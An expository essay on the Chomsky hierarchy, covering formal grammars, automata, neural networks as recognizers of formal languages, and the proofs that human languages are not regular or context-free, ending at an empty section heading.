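# Human Language in the Chomsky Hierarchy and What It Implies for Neural Networks

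## Formal languages, grammars and neural sequence models

Formal language theory is the branch of mathematics that studies sets of strings and the finite devices that can describe them. Its best-known classification, the Chomsky hierarchy, sorts these sets into four nested classes by the kind of grammar needed to generate them or, equivalently, the kind of memory a machine needs to recognize them. Linguists use the hierarchy to study how complex human syntax is, while computer scientists use it to study what machines can compute and, in recent decades, have often applied it to neural networks.

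The subject goes back to two papers by the linguist Noam Chomsky. In *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), he compared three types of grammar by asking whether each could generate all and only the sentences of English. In *On certain formal properties of grammars* (1959), he generalized the comparison into a ranking, in which each added restriction on the form of the rules shrinks the set of languages the grammars can generate.

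### Strings, grammars and derivations

An alphabet is a finite, non-empty set of symbols. A string is a finite sequence of symbols from the alphabet, and a formal language is any set of such strings, finite or infinite. The symbols can be letters or digits, but in the study of syntax they are usually whole words, so an English sentence is a string and English is the set of all its grammatical sentences. This idealization assumes a sharp line between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Chomsky relied on clear cases, which a grammar of English must at least get right. For example, English speakers accept "John ate a sandwich" and reject "Sandwich a ate John".

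Nobody can list an infinite language in full, so studying one requires a finite description, such as a grammar. Most languages have no grammar, because there are only countably many finite grammars but uncountably many languages. The important question is whether a particular type of grammar can describe a language people care about, such as English.

*The Chomsky Hierarchy* (Hunter, 2020) defines a rewriting grammar as a set of terminal symbols (the alphabet of the language), a set of nonterminal symbols (labels that never appear in a finished string), a start symbol chosen from the nonterminals, and a finite list of rules. A rule α → β allows α to be replaced by β wherever α occurs. A derivation is a sequence of such replacements that begins with the start symbol, and the grammar generates a string of terminals if some derivation ends in that string.

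Take the language aⁿbⁿ, which contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on: some number of a's followed by exactly as many b's. Two rules are enough:

S → aSb  
S → ab

Using the first rule twice and the second once gives this derivation:

S ⇒ aSb ⇒ aaSbb ⇒ aaabbb

Each use of the first rule adds one a on the left and one b on the right, so the two counts stay equal. Chomsky gave the same grammar in 1956, with Z in place of S.

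Rules for a fragment of English look much the same. The rules Sentence → NP VP, VP → Verb NP, Verb → took, and NP → the man or the book can produce "the man took the book". The derivation also gives a tree, because each replacement links a nonterminal to the words that came from it. A string of words is a phrase if a single node in the tree produces exactly those words, as VP does for "took the book" but no node does for "man took".

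### The four classes

Restricting the form of the rules gives the four classes. Each class has a matching automaton, an abstract machine that acts as a recognizer by reading a string and deciding whether it belongs to the language. In the table, a stands for a terminal, A and B for nonterminals, and Greek letters for strings of terminals, nonterminals or both.

| Class | Form of the rules | Automaton | Memory | Example |
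|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular (type 3) | A → a or A → aB | Finite-state automaton | A fixed number of states | Strings of a's and b's with an odd number of a's |
| Context-free (type 2) | A → γ | Pushdown automaton | States plus an unlimited stack | aⁿbⁿ |
| Context-sensitive (type 1) | αAβ → αγβ, with γ not empty | Linear bounded automaton | States plus a tape whose length is proportional to the input | ww: any non-empty string followed by an exact copy of itself |
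| Recursively enumerable (type 0) | γ → α, with γ not empty | Turing machine | States plus an unlimited tape | Descriptions of Turing machines that eventually halt |

Every regular language is context-free, every context-free language is context-sensitive (apart from a technicality about the empty string), and every context-sensitive language is recursively enumerable. The containments are strict, so each step up adds languages that no grammar of the lower type can generate.

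A finite-state automaton's only memory is its current state. To check for an odd number of a's, it needs two states, "odd so far" and "even so far", and it switches between them at every a. It can't recognize the language aⁿbⁿ, because it would have to distinguish every possible number of a's, and that number has no upper limit. Hunter argues that because the automaton has finitely many states, it must be in the same state after two different numbers of a's, say 73 and 94. If it accepts 73 a's followed by 73 b's, it will also wrongly accept 94 a's followed by 73 b's.

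A pushdown automaton solves this with a stack, a pile of symbols on which it can add (push) or remove (pop) only the top item. It pushes a marker for each a, pops one for each b, and accepts the string if the stack empties exactly when the string ends. A stack also handles mirror-image strings such as abba, in which the last item opened is the first to be matched. Linguists call this pattern a nested dependency.

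Copied strings such as abab have the opposite order. Their symbols are matched in the order in which they first appeared, a pattern that linguists call a crossing dependency. A machine that has pushed a and then b onto its stack has b on top when it must match a. This is an intuition rather than a proof, but no other way of using the stack works either, so the copy language ww is not context-free. It is context-sensitive, because a machine that can move freely over a tape can compare the two halves symbol by symbol.

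The context-sensitive class goes far beyond copying, though. It includes the strings of a's whose length is a prime number, which don't look like anything in a human language. Linguists who think context-free grammars are slightly too weak therefore usually move up to a small region just above the context-free class, called mildly context-sensitive, rather than to the whole context-sensitive class. The recursively enumerable class contains every language that any computation can recognize. For example, a Turing machine can accept the description of a halting machine by simulating it until it halts, but if the simulated machine never halts, the simulation doesn't end.

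Experiments on neural networks often use a finer division. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) separates the deterministic context-free languages, which a pushdown automaton can recognize without guessing, from the other context-free languages. The language of mirror-image strings with a marker in the middle, such as ab#ba, is deterministic. Without the marker, the automaton has to guess where the middle is. The paper also distinguishes the counter languages, which a finite automaton can recognize with one or more integer counters while reading the string one symbol at a time. Counters are enough for aⁿbⁿ, and even for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which is not context-free. But they can't store the order of a long string of symbols, so they aren't enough for mirror images. The counter languages therefore don't fit between two levels of the hierarchy.

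### Same strings, different trees

A grammar generates a set of strings and assigns structures to them. The set of strings is its weak generative capacity, and the set of structures is its strong generative capacity. The rules S → aS and S → a generate every non-empty string of a's, and so do S → Sa and S → a. The two grammars are weakly equivalent, but the first assigns right-branching trees and the second assigns left-branching trees.

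For a linguist, the trees matter at least as much as the strings. In Chomsky's 1956 example, a simple grammar of English gives the string "they are flying planes" two trees. In one tree "flying planes" is a phrase, as in "those specks on the horizon are flying planes", and in the other "are flying" is a phrase, as in "those pilots are flying planes". A grammar with only one of the trees could generate exactly the same strings but would not account for the ambiguity.

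A grammar can also generate the right strings with trees that make no sense. Hunter works through a context-sensitive grammar that derives "will John come" from the order of "John will come" by swapping the first two words, rewriting one symbol at a time. The resulting tree classifies "will" as a noun phrase and "John" as an auxiliary verb.

A language's place in the hierarchy depends on weak generative capacity, which concerns the strings a grammar generates and not the structures it assigns to them. This makes proofs about human languages possible, because speakers can judge strings but can't directly report trees. However, even a context-free grammar that generated exactly the strings of a human language might not describe how speakers put those strings together.

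### Two closure properties

Proofs about human languages usually isolate a well-behaved fragment of the language and simplify it, using two operations that always turn a context-free language into another context-free language.

A homomorphism replaces each symbol with a fixed string, possibly the empty one. For example, it might turn every noun into a, every verb into b, and delete everything else. Applying a homomorphism to a context-free language gives another context-free language, because the same replacements can be made in the rules of its grammar.

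The other operation is intersection with a regular language, which keeps only the strings that also fit some regular pattern. The result is again context-free, because a single pushdown automaton can run the pushdown automaton for the first language and the finite-state automaton for the second side by side, accepting only if both accept. This needs only finitely many combined states and one stack. The same construction does not work for two context-free languages, since the combined machine would need two stacks, and their intersection may not be context-free. For example, the strings aⁿbⁿ followed by any number of c's form a context-free language, and so do any number of a's followed by bⁿcⁿ, but their intersection is the language of strings aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which is not context-free.

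These closure properties can show that a language is not context-free. For example, let L be the language of all strings with equally many a's, b's and c's in any order. Intersecting L with the regular language of strings in which all the a's come first, then all the b's, then all the c's, leaves aⁿbⁿcⁿ (plus the empty string). If L were context-free, this intersection would be too. It isn't, so L is not context-free. Regular languages are also closed under both operations, so the same method can show that a language is not regular.

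### How neural networks read strings

A neural network is a function made of matrix multiplications and simple nonlinear steps. Training adjusts its numerical weights to reduce its errors on examples. To read a string, the network first turns each symbol into a vector, a list of numbers. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) describes three common architectures in one scheme. Each turns a string of n symbols into a sequence of hidden vectors h₀, h₁, …, hₙ, and a small output layer, called a head, computes the answer from these vectors.

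A simple recurrent network, or simple RNN, reads from left to right and keeps one hidden vector as its memory. At step t it combines the previous hidden vector with the vector xₜ of the current symbol:

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

The weights W, U and b are the same at every step, and the function tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. The hidden vector serves as the network's state, like the state of an automaton. Its size is fixed regardless of the string's length, so everything the network needs from earlier symbols has to fit into it.

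An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network with a second vector, the memory cell c, that changes by addition:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and gₜ is the candidate new content. The forget gate fₜ controls how much old content stays in the cell, and the input gate iₜ controls how much new content enters. Both are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes at each step from the current symbol and the previous hidden vector. A third gate controls how much of the cell passes into the hidden vector. When both fₜ and iₜ are close to 1, the cell keeps running totals, so an LSTM can use it as a set of counters, for example by adding one at every a and subtracting one at every b.

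A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, has no running state. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition. Each symbol's vector is the sum of an embedding for the symbol and an embedding for its position. The vectors then pass through a fixed number of layers, which doesn't grow with the length of the string. Each layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every position. The score between two positions is the dot product of one's query with the other's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension. For each query, the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted average of all the value vectors. This step is called attention, and a layer usually runs several copies of it, called heads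 (not the output heads above), in parallel. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. With future masking, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions.

Any of these networks becomes a recognizer with the addition of a head that maps the last hidden vector to a single probability,

p = σ(v · hₙ + b)

where v and b are weights that training adjusts and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network accepts the string if p is at least ½. Training then needs labelled strings, some in the language and some outside it, and each string supplies only one bit of feedback. Many researchers have preferred to train on the next symbol instead, which gives feedback at every position. This comes in two versions. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next symbol, including a special end marker. A next-symbol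 predictor outputs the set of symbols that could legally come next. For aⁿbⁿ, the right set after aa is a or b, after aab it is b alone, and after aabb it is the end marker alone.

A language model can also be used as a recognizer. Strobl and colleagues describe a definition in which the model generates a string exactly when it gives every symbol in the string at least some fixed probability ε. The threshold applies to single symbols because the probability of a whole string usually shrinks as the string gets longer, even when every symbol is correct.

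Delétang and colleagues trained networks to turn one string into another, for example to reverse it, reasoning that no general method produces a finite set of non-members good enough to train a recognizer on. Butoi and colleagues train recognizers, and get their harder non-members by making a few random edits to strings in the language. They object that the Chomsky hierarchy classifies sets of strings, not functions from strings to strings, so results on string-to-string tasks bear on it only by analogy. The objection seems right by definition, but it leaves open how often the two kinds of test give different results in practice.

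The hierarchy's distinctions depend on strings having no maximum length. With a maximum, every language is finite and therefore regular, since an automaton can simply store the list of strings. In 1956, Chomsky answered the objection that real sentences are always finite by arguing that a cap on the length of English sentences would make a finite-state grammar possible, but one too complicated to be of much use. Real inputs to neural networks are also finite, so researchers usually train a network on short strings and test it on much longer ones, which it cannot handle by memorizing the training strings. Success on such a test is called length generalization.

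Most mathematical linguists think that human syntax lies slightly above the context-free class. If they are right, what does that imply for any learner of a human language? Can recurrent networks, transformers or networks with an added stack learn formal languages of that kind, and does their performance on artificial strings show anything about the recursive structure that people acquire?

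## Nested clauses and the argument that human language is not regular

The oldest result about where human language belongs in the hierarchy is a negative one. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), a short book that grew out of lectures to undergraduates at MIT, Chomsky argued that no finite-state automaton can produce all and only the sentences of English. A common version of the argument uses nouns and verbs and has four premises:

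1. English allows a clause inside another clause, with words of the outer clause on both sides of it.
2. Every subject noun in such a sentence needs its own verb.
3. The grammar of English sets no limit on the depth of this nesting.
4. No finite-state automaton can match an unlimited number of pairs.

The sentence "the mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" is very hard to read, but it is built from "the mouse died" in ordinary steps. Adding a relative clause to identify the mouse gives "the mouse the cat bit died", and adding another to identify the cat gives the full sentence. The dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died. The first noun goes with the last verb and the last noun with the first verb, so this is a nested dependency. If we replace every noun with a and every verb with b, and drop "the", the three sentences become ab, aabb and aaabbb. Each further relative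 clause adds one noun and one verb, which gives the language aⁿbⁿ.

Chomsky's examples in 1957 were pairs of words such as "if" and "then", "either" and "or", and "man" and "is" (as in "the man who said that it was raining is arriving today"). A sentence can go between the two words of a pair, and that sentence can contain another pair. Because "if" goes with "then" and not with "or", the second words of the nested pairs have to come in the reverse order of the first words, so counting them isn't enough. Nouns and verbs that agree in number follow the same pattern. In "the mice the cat the dog chases bites die", the nouns are plural, singular, singular and the verbs are singular, singular, plural.

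### From examples to a proof

Pullum (2011), in *On the mathematical foundations of Syntactic Structures*, points out that *Syntactic Structures* doesn't prove its claim that English is not regular, and argues that the 1956 paper it cites for a proof doesn't contain a sound one. Part of the problem is that "if" doesn't require "then", as in "if it rains, we'll stay in", and "then" can appear without "if". Pullum doubts that English has any pair of words in which the first strictly requires the second.

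The argument from nested clauses also has a logical problem, because a regular language can have subsets that are not regular. For example, the set of all strings of a's and b's is regular, but its subset aⁿbⁿ is not. Finding nested sentences in English therefore doesn't prove that English is not regular. A proof must also show that English excludes certain strings.

The proof uses two closure properties of regular languages: the intersection of two regular languages is regular, and a regular language stays regular when each word is replaced by a fixed symbol or deleted. The strings that consist of "the mouse", then "the cat" any number of times, then "ate" any number of times, then "died" form a regular language, because the two numbers don't have to agree. Intersecting this language with English keeps grammatical strings such as "the mouse the cat ate died" and "the mouse the cat the cat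 ate ate died", in which one cat eats another. It removes "the mouse the cat died" and "the mouse the cat ate ate died". The remaining strings are exactly those with equally many occurrences of "the cat" and "ate". ("Chased" might let in strings with too many verbs, because it can also be a participle, as in "the mouse chased by the cat".) Replacing each noun with a and each verb with b, and deleting "the", gives exactly aⁿbⁿ. If English were regular, aⁿbⁿ would be regular too, which it is not.

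The previous section showed that this language is not regular, because an automaton with finitely many states must reach the same state after reading two different numbers of a's. The pumping lemma, a standard tool for such proofs, generalizes that argument: every long enough string in a regular language contains a stretch that can be cut out or repeated without leaving the language.

This makes the fourth premise a theorem, but the others are still claims about English, so the proof is only as reliable as the judgments supporting them.

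### Why the position of the clause matters

Sentences can grow without limit and still be easy for a finite-state automaton to process. "The dog chased the cat that bit the mouse that died" reports the same three events as the nested sentence, but each new clause comes after the previous clause's verb. The automaton therefore has nothing to keep in memory and can repeat the same loop for every new clause.

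The difficulty comes from center-embedding, in which a clause sits inside another with material on both sides. In a grammar this corresponds to self-embedding, where a nonterminal can produce a string that contains the same nonterminal with something on each side, as in the rule S → aSb. Hunter cites a theorem from Chomsky's 1959 paper that a context-free language cannot be generated by any finite-state grammar exactly when every context-free grammar for it is self-embedding. Langendoen (1975), in *Finite-State Parsing of Phrase-Structure Languages and the Status of Readjustment Rules*, calls this the Chomsky-Bar-Hillel theorem because Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and two colleagues proved it independently.

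The word "every" is essential because a regular language can also have a self-embedding grammar. For example, the grammar S → aSa, S → aa, S → a is self-embedding, but it generates just the non-empty strings of a's, which a regular grammar can also generate. The nesting in this grammar doesn't constrain the strings, but nesting in English does, because the words before an embedded clause restrict the words after it.

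### Dyck languages

Mathematicians strip nesting down to its essentials in the Dyck languages, which consist of correctly balanced brackets. With two types of bracket, ({}){} belongs to the language and ({)} does not, because the round bracket closes while the curly one inside it is still open. Three rules generate the whole language:

S → (S)S  
S → {S}S  
S → the empty string

Each additional type of bracket needs one more rule. With a single type, a recognizer only has to count the open brackets and check that the count never drops below zero and ends at zero. With two or more types, it also has to store the order of the open brackets, which requires a stack. The sentence about the mice is an example of the second case, with singular and plural as the two types.

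Results about Dyck languages matter well beyond brackets because of a theorem by Chomsky and the mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger. In its usual form, it states that for every context-free language L there is a Dyck language D, a regular language R and a homomorphism h such that

L = h(D ∩ R)

One type of bracket is enough to get aⁿbⁿ. R contains the strings of one or more opening brackets followed by one or more closing brackets. The balanced strings in R are (), (()), ((())) and so on, and h turns each opening bracket into a and each closing bracket into b. Mirror-image strings need two types of bracket, again with all the opening brackets first. This time h turns both round brackets into a and both curly brackets into b, so ({}) becomes abba.

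The general proof encodes a derivation tree as a string of brackets, with a separate type of bracket for each place in each rule. A finite-state automaton can check whether neighbouring brackets fit the rules, because that check is local. Only the balancing of the brackets has to be checked over long distances. In this sense, all context-free structure consists of balanced brackets plus a regular constraint.

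Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, give this theorem as the reason researchers often use Dyck languages as the standard example of context-free structure when they study neural networks. But a network that recognizes Dyck languages may not be able to recognize every context-free language, because the homomorphism can turn an opening bracket and its closing bracket into the same letter, as in abba, where nothing marks the middle.

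### How deeply people nest clauses

Critics most often dispute the premise of unlimited depth, and people don't behave as if it were true. Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 genuine examples of one center-embedded clause inside another, from English, Finnish, French, German, Latin, Swedish and Danish. The deepest written examples had three levels of embedding, and even two levels were practically absent from speech. Karlsson found no examples of the pattern in the mouse sentence, where each noun is the object of the next clause's verb. Most of the embedded clauses were relative clauses that specified the subject of the clause around them.

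Karlsson concludes that unlimited center-embedding is not a central design feature of language in use. He links multiple embedding to writing, particularly the long periodic sentences of writers such as Aristotle, Cicero and Livy.

These findings are strong evidence about use but weaker evidence about grammar, since people have many reasons not to write a sentence that their grammar allows. A corpus also can't show that nesting can continue without limit, as the proof requires. *A Corpus Investigation of Syntactic Embedding in Pirahã*, a study of a language of the Brazilian Amazon, searched for center-embedding on the grounds that it would indicate a grammar that is at least context-free. But any finite set of examples has some greatest depth, and a regular language can include nesting down to that depth.

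### Competence and performance

The usual defence of the premise that grammar sets no limit on nesting separates competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge with limited memory and attention. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, trace this explanation of the limits on nesting to work by Victor Yngve in 1960 and by George Miller and Chomsky in 1963. In Miller and Chomsky's account, a speaker stores a grammar without a depth limit but has only a small working space for applying it. Similarly, someone who knows how to multiply may fail to multiply two six-digit numbers in their head but succeed with pencil and paper, without learning any new rule. A device built to handle only small numbers might match the person's mental arithmetic on those numbers, but extra paper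 wouldn't help it multiply larger ones.

Ziv and colleagues give three reasons to attribute this difficulty to memory rather than grammar. First, deeply nested sentences feel difficult, and people slow down and make errors on them, whereas "John ate apple the" is simply wrong. Second, the difficulty increases with each level of nesting rather than starting at a particular depth. Third, it varies with things that shouldn't affect a rule about depth, such as whether the innermost noun is a pronoun, as in "the mouse the cat I chased bit died," which has as many clauses as the original. Experiments on how people and language models process such sentences give more complicated results, but all three observations fit a memory limit better than a rule that forbids a third clause.

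A fixed limit on how many open clauses memory can hold would not explain everything in Karlsson's data. The mouse pattern is completely absent from it, even though other patterns reach three levels. Some constructions must be harder to process than others, or speakers must have conventions about which clauses to nest.

*Multilinear Grammar* (2016) goes further and rejects the separation. It argues that a realistic grammar should need only a finite working memory, with no second grammar of unlimited memory behind it. On this view, center-embedding is a late development in which people began to use clauses from the end of a sentence in the middle as well, helped by the extra time and memory that writing provides. The paper accepts Chomsky's result, with restrictions, for written language and rehearsed speech, but not for spontaneous speech.

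### What a depth limit costs

The proof fails if nesting depth has a fixed limit. A pushdown automaton whose stack never holds more than m symbols has only finitely many possible stack contents, so a finite-state automaton can use one state for each. Any context-free language with a fixed limit on center-embedding is therefore regular. In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky answered this objection as he did the one about sentence length, by explaining that linguists assume languages are infinite to simplify their description. On this reading, unlimited depth is part of the simplest theory of the sentences people accept, rather than an observed fact about English.

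Counting states shows how much simplicity is at stake. Take the Dyck language with k types of bracket, and allow at most m brackets to be open at once. If j brackets are open, there are kʲ possibilities for what they are, so the number of situations to distinguish is

1 + k + k² + … + kᵐ

The automaton needs a different state for each of them. For any two different lists of open brackets, there is a sequence of closing brackets that correctly completes one and not the other. Letting the automaton guess doesn't reduce the number. (An automaton that must have a move for every symbol needs one more state, for strings that have already gone wrong.)

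| Types of bracket | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Rules in the unlimited grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 63 | 3 |
| 10 | 11 | 111 | 1,111 | 111,111 | 11 |
| 100 | 101 | 10,101 | 1,010,101 | 10,101,010,101 | 101 |

With more than one type, the number of states grows exponentially with depth, while the context-free grammar stays the same size. But this growth alone doesn't settle the argument at the depths Karlsson found. Singular and plural nouns nested three deep need only 15 states. Even 1,111 states can be encoded in 11 bits of memory, and compact network constructions for bounded Dyck languages take advantage of this. A context-free grammar can also encode the depth limit by giving S a different label at each depth, which takes roughly m copies of each rule rather than an exponential number.

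The better reply is that those copies don't explain why agreement works the same way at every depth. A singular noun takes a singular verb whether its clause is the outermost one or sits inside two others. This is a single fact in the unlimited grammar, but a separate fact for each level in the automaton and in the grammar with labels for depth. An automaton or depth-labeled grammar of the same size could just as well require singular nouns to take singular verbs at depth one and plural verbs at depth two.

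## Crossing dependencies and the proof that human language is not context-free

A context-free grammar can state the rule for nested agreement once and apply it at any depth. In 1956, Chomsky left open whether such grammars could generate the strings of every human language. By the 1970s, most linguists believed they could not. In *Natural Languages and Context-Free Languages*, Pullum and Gazdar (1982) examined the published arguments for that belief and concluded that all of them failed.

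Some of the belief that human language is not context-free came from textbook claims that phrase structure rules cannot handle agreement between distant words, such as "problems" and "were" in "which problems did your professor say she thought were unsolvable?" Pullum and Gazdar answered with a finite-state grammar for such questions. Its separate nonterminals for singular and plural are enough to enforce agreement across any distance.

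### Arguments from English and Mohawk

Chomsky offered a more technical argument in 1963, based on comparatives such as "that one is wider than this one is deep", but it contained two mistakes. He judged "that one is wider than this one is wide" to be ungrammatical and inferred that English requires the two compared phrases to differ, yet by 1977 he was accepting sentences like "this desk is higher than that one is high". He also claimed that no context-free grammar could enforce a difference between two strings, but Pullum and Gazdar wrote one that does.

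A pushdown automaton can do the same job by guessing a position at which the two strings differ. It pushes one marker for each symbol before that position and records the symbol it finds there. As it reads the second string, it pops one marker per symbol, and when the stack is empty it checks that the next symbol differs from the recorded one. If the strings differ in length, it only has to count. Checking that two strings are identical is harder, because the automaton would have to compare every position.

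Other arguments failed because they relied on facts about meaning, not grammar. The social theorist Jon Elster argued from sentences that list the digits of pi. He assumed that a sentence introducing a million digits is ungrammatical unless a million digits follow. But "here are six random integers: 3, 17, 8, 9, 41" is grammatical, even though it is false because it lists only five.

The argument from "respectively" has a similar problem. Langendoen claimed in 1977 that English allows "the woman and the men smokes and drink respectively", where each verb agrees with the noun in the same position, and excludes every mismatch, which would create a crossing pattern of unlimited length. Pullum and Gazdar reject this sentence and can tolerate only the version with plural verbs throughout ("smoke and drink"), which leaves no agreement to match up. The number of items doesn't have to match either.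 After pointing out two people in a photograph, a speaker can say "they live in Chicago and Columbus respectively", with one pronoun for two cities.

The best-known argument, made by Paul Postal in 1964, was about Mohawk, an Iroquoian language of Quebec and New York State. A Mohawk verb can contain the noun stem of its object, as in the single word "he-meat-eats". Speakers can turn "meat-eat" into a noun, "meat-eating", and include that noun in another verb, so there is no longest noun stem. Mohawk also has sentences of the form "I house-like that house", meaning "I like that house", in which the stem inside the verb repeats the stem of the object. Postal held that the two stems must be identical, which would make these sentences a version of the copy language ww.

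Postal inferred that Mohawk is not context-free from the fact that it contains an infinite set of sentences with this copied form. This inference is the typical error in the older literature. As with nested clauses, such a subset proves nothing about the whole language unless the mismatched strings are ungrammatical. Only then can intersecting the language with a regular language isolate the subset.

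Langendoen repaired the mathematics of Postal's argument by intersecting Mohawk with a regular set of sentences of the form "the man x-house-admired that y-house", where x and y are any sequences of "liking-of" and "praising-of". If these sentences are grammatical only when x = y, Mohawk is not context-free. Pullum and Gazdar object that the others are grammatical too. In Mohawk, "I house-like John" means "I like John's house", so the stem inside the verb can name something that belongs to the object. A sentence with two different stems would then have an absurd but grammatical reading, such as "the man admired that liking-of-house's praising-of-house". Pullum and Gazdar infer this from Postal's shorter examples and report no judgments on the long sentences. Still, the burden of proof is on Postal's argument, which requires those sentences to be ungrammatical.

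An argument by Arnold Zwicky from 1963 held up better. Suppose the largest number with a one-word name is a zillion. English speakers can then say "one zillion zillion, one zillion, and one" but not "one zillion, one zillion zillion, and one", because each group must contain more zillions than the next. A single stack can't check this along an unlimited list, since comparing the second group with the first uses up the count needed for the third. Pullum and Gazdar accepted the mathematics but argued that the rule belongs to arithmetic, because adults have to teach it to children who already speak English well. Someone who counts number names as part of English could reject that reply, though it would be odd to rest a claim about human syntax on number names.

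### Why Dutch was not enough

The Dutch argument came closer. When a Dutch subordinate clause contains several verbs of this kind, the nouns come first and the verbs follow in the same order. Kallmeyer and Bladier (2018), in *Parsing Beyond Context-Free Grammars*, give this example:

| dat | Jan | Piet | de kinderen | zag | helpen | zwemmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| that | Jan | Piet | the children | saw | help | swim |

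The clause means "that Jan saw Piet help the children swim". Jan goes with "saw", Piet with "help" and the children with "swim", so the dependencies cross. The grammar sets no limit on the number of these dependencies.

But nothing in the words shows which noun goes with which verb. Swapping Piet and the children gives another grammatical clause with a different meaning. Kallmeyer and Bladier conclude that the strings amount roughly to nᵏvᵏ, some number of nouns followed by equally many verbs. This is aⁿbⁿ with different letters, so the same two-rule grammar generates it. That grammar produces the right strings but the wrong trees, because it pairs the first noun with the last verb and so makes Jan the one who swims.

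Pullum and Gazdar wrote a fuller context-free grammar for Dutch, which also supplies the right number of objects when some of the verbs are intransitive. It generates clauses such as "that Jan will let Marie see Arabic write Pieter". They count these as grammatical, since a person could be called Arabic and a language Pieter. They don't claim that their trees help in working out what a Dutch sentence means.

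Bresnan, Kaplan and colleagues, in *Cross-serial Dependencies in Dutch*, argued from structure instead. They proposed trees for these clauses on linguistic grounds and showed that no context-free grammar generates that set of trees. If they are right, context-free grammars lack the strong generative capacity to describe Dutch, though no one had shown that they lack the weak generative capacity. Shieber (1985), in *Evidence Against the Context-Freeness of Natural Language*, points out that this result depends on accepting those trees. The competing analyses he lists are not context-free in structure either, although one keeps the strings context-free.

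### The Swiss German proof

Shieber found the Dutch word order in Swiss German, where each verb also determines the case marking on its object. The verb "hälfe" (help) takes a dative object, such as "em Hans". The verbs "laa" (let) and "aastriiche" (paint) take accusative objects, such as "de Hans" or "es huus" (the house). Each clause below follows "Jan säit das" (Jan says that).

| Clause | Word for word | Speakers' judgment |
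|---|---|---|
| mer em Hans es huus hälfed aastriiche | we Hans-DAT the house-ACC helped paint | Grammatical |
| mer de Hans es huus lönd aastriiche | we Hans-ACC the house-ACC let paint | Grammatical |
| mer em Hans es huus lönd aastriiche | we Hans-DAT the house-ACC let paint | Ungrammatical |
| mer de Hans em huus lönd aastriiche | we Hans-ACC the house-DAT let paint | Ungrammatical |
| mer d'chind em Hans es huus lönd hälfe aastriiche | we the children-ACC Hans-DAT the house-ACC let help paint | Grammatical |
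| mer d'chind de Hans es huus lönd hälfe aastriiche | we the children-ACC Hans-ACC the house-ACC let help paint | Ungrammatical |

The dependencies cross as in Dutch, but here a wrong pairing makes the sentence ungrammatical rather than just changing its meaning. Shieber's proof uses a variant with "haend wele" (have wanted), which puts "laa" and "hälfe" in the infinitive, so each verb keeps the same form however often it occurs. The table lists the pieces of the sentence in order, with the letter that stands for each.

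| Letter | Swiss German | Word for word |
|---|---|---|
| w | Jan säit das mer | Jan says that we |
| a | d'chind | the children-ACC |
| b | em Hans | Hans-DAT |
| x | es huus haend wele | the house-ACC have wanted |
| c | laa | let |
| d | hälfe | help |
| y | aastriiche | paint |

The whole sentence means that, according to Jan, we wanted to let the children help Hans paint the house. Shieber makes four claims about sentences like it:

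1. A subordinate clause can have all its verbs after all its noun phrases.
2. Among such clauses, some are grammatical in which every "d'chind" comes before every "em Hans" and every "laa" before every "hälfe".
3. In these clauses, "laa" must occur as often as "d'chind", and "hälfe" as often as "em Hans".
4. The number of verbs has no upper limit.

The rest is mathematics. Let L be the set of all Swiss German sentences, and suppose that L is context-free. Replace each piece in the table with its letter and everything else with z. This is a homomorphism, f, so f(L) is context-free too. (Strictly, a homomorphism replaces single words. But one can first select the right sentences with a regular language, then turn one word of each piece into its letter and delete the others.)

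Next, intersect f(L) with the regular language

w a\* b\* x c\* d\* y

where a star means "any number of times, including none". This removes every sentence that contains a z or has its pieces in another order. By the four claims, what remains is

w aᵐ bⁿ x cᵐ dⁿ y

for all numbers m and n. With m = 2 and n = 1, for instance, Jan says that we have wanted to let the children let the children help Hans paint the house. A second homomorphism deletes w, x and y and leaves aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ.

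Kallmeyer and Bladier finish the proof with the pumping lemma for context-free languages. By this lemma, every long enough string in a context-free language contains two stretches, close together and not both empty, that can be repeated or removed together without leaving the language. Take the string aᵏbᵏcᵏdᵏ, with k so large that the two stretches cannot reach across a whole block of one letter. They can't include both a's and c's, because all the b's lie in between, or both b's and d's, because all the c's do. Repeating them therefore changes the number of some letter without changing the number of its partner, and the new string is not in the language. So aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ is not context-free. It was obtained from L by homomorphisms and intersection with a regular language, which preserve context-freeness, so L is not context-free either.

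The third claim needs some care, because verbs sometimes lack an object. *Topics in Zurich German Syntax* (Cooper 1994), a thesis by a native speaker, has an example meaning "he promises to help weed", in which "hälfe" has no dative object. Shieber replies in a note that the claim only has to hold for clauses with as many noun phrases as verbs. That isn't quite enough, because no finite-state automaton can check that the two numbers are equal, so the intersection cannot remove the clauses where they differ. But the proof still works if a verb can lack an object while every object needs a verb. The intersection then contains the strings with no more a's than c's and no more b's than d's. The proof again starts with k of each letter. If the two stretches contain any a's or b's, repeating them produces too many a's or b's, and if they contain only c's and d's, cutting them out leaves too few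 c's or d's.

The result is a lower bound on the grammatical power that human languages require. It does not show that they need the full power of context-sensitive grammars, or that crossing clauses are hard to parse. Shieber notes that a parser can process both the Dutch and the Swiss German constructions in time proportional to their length.

### Objections to the four claims

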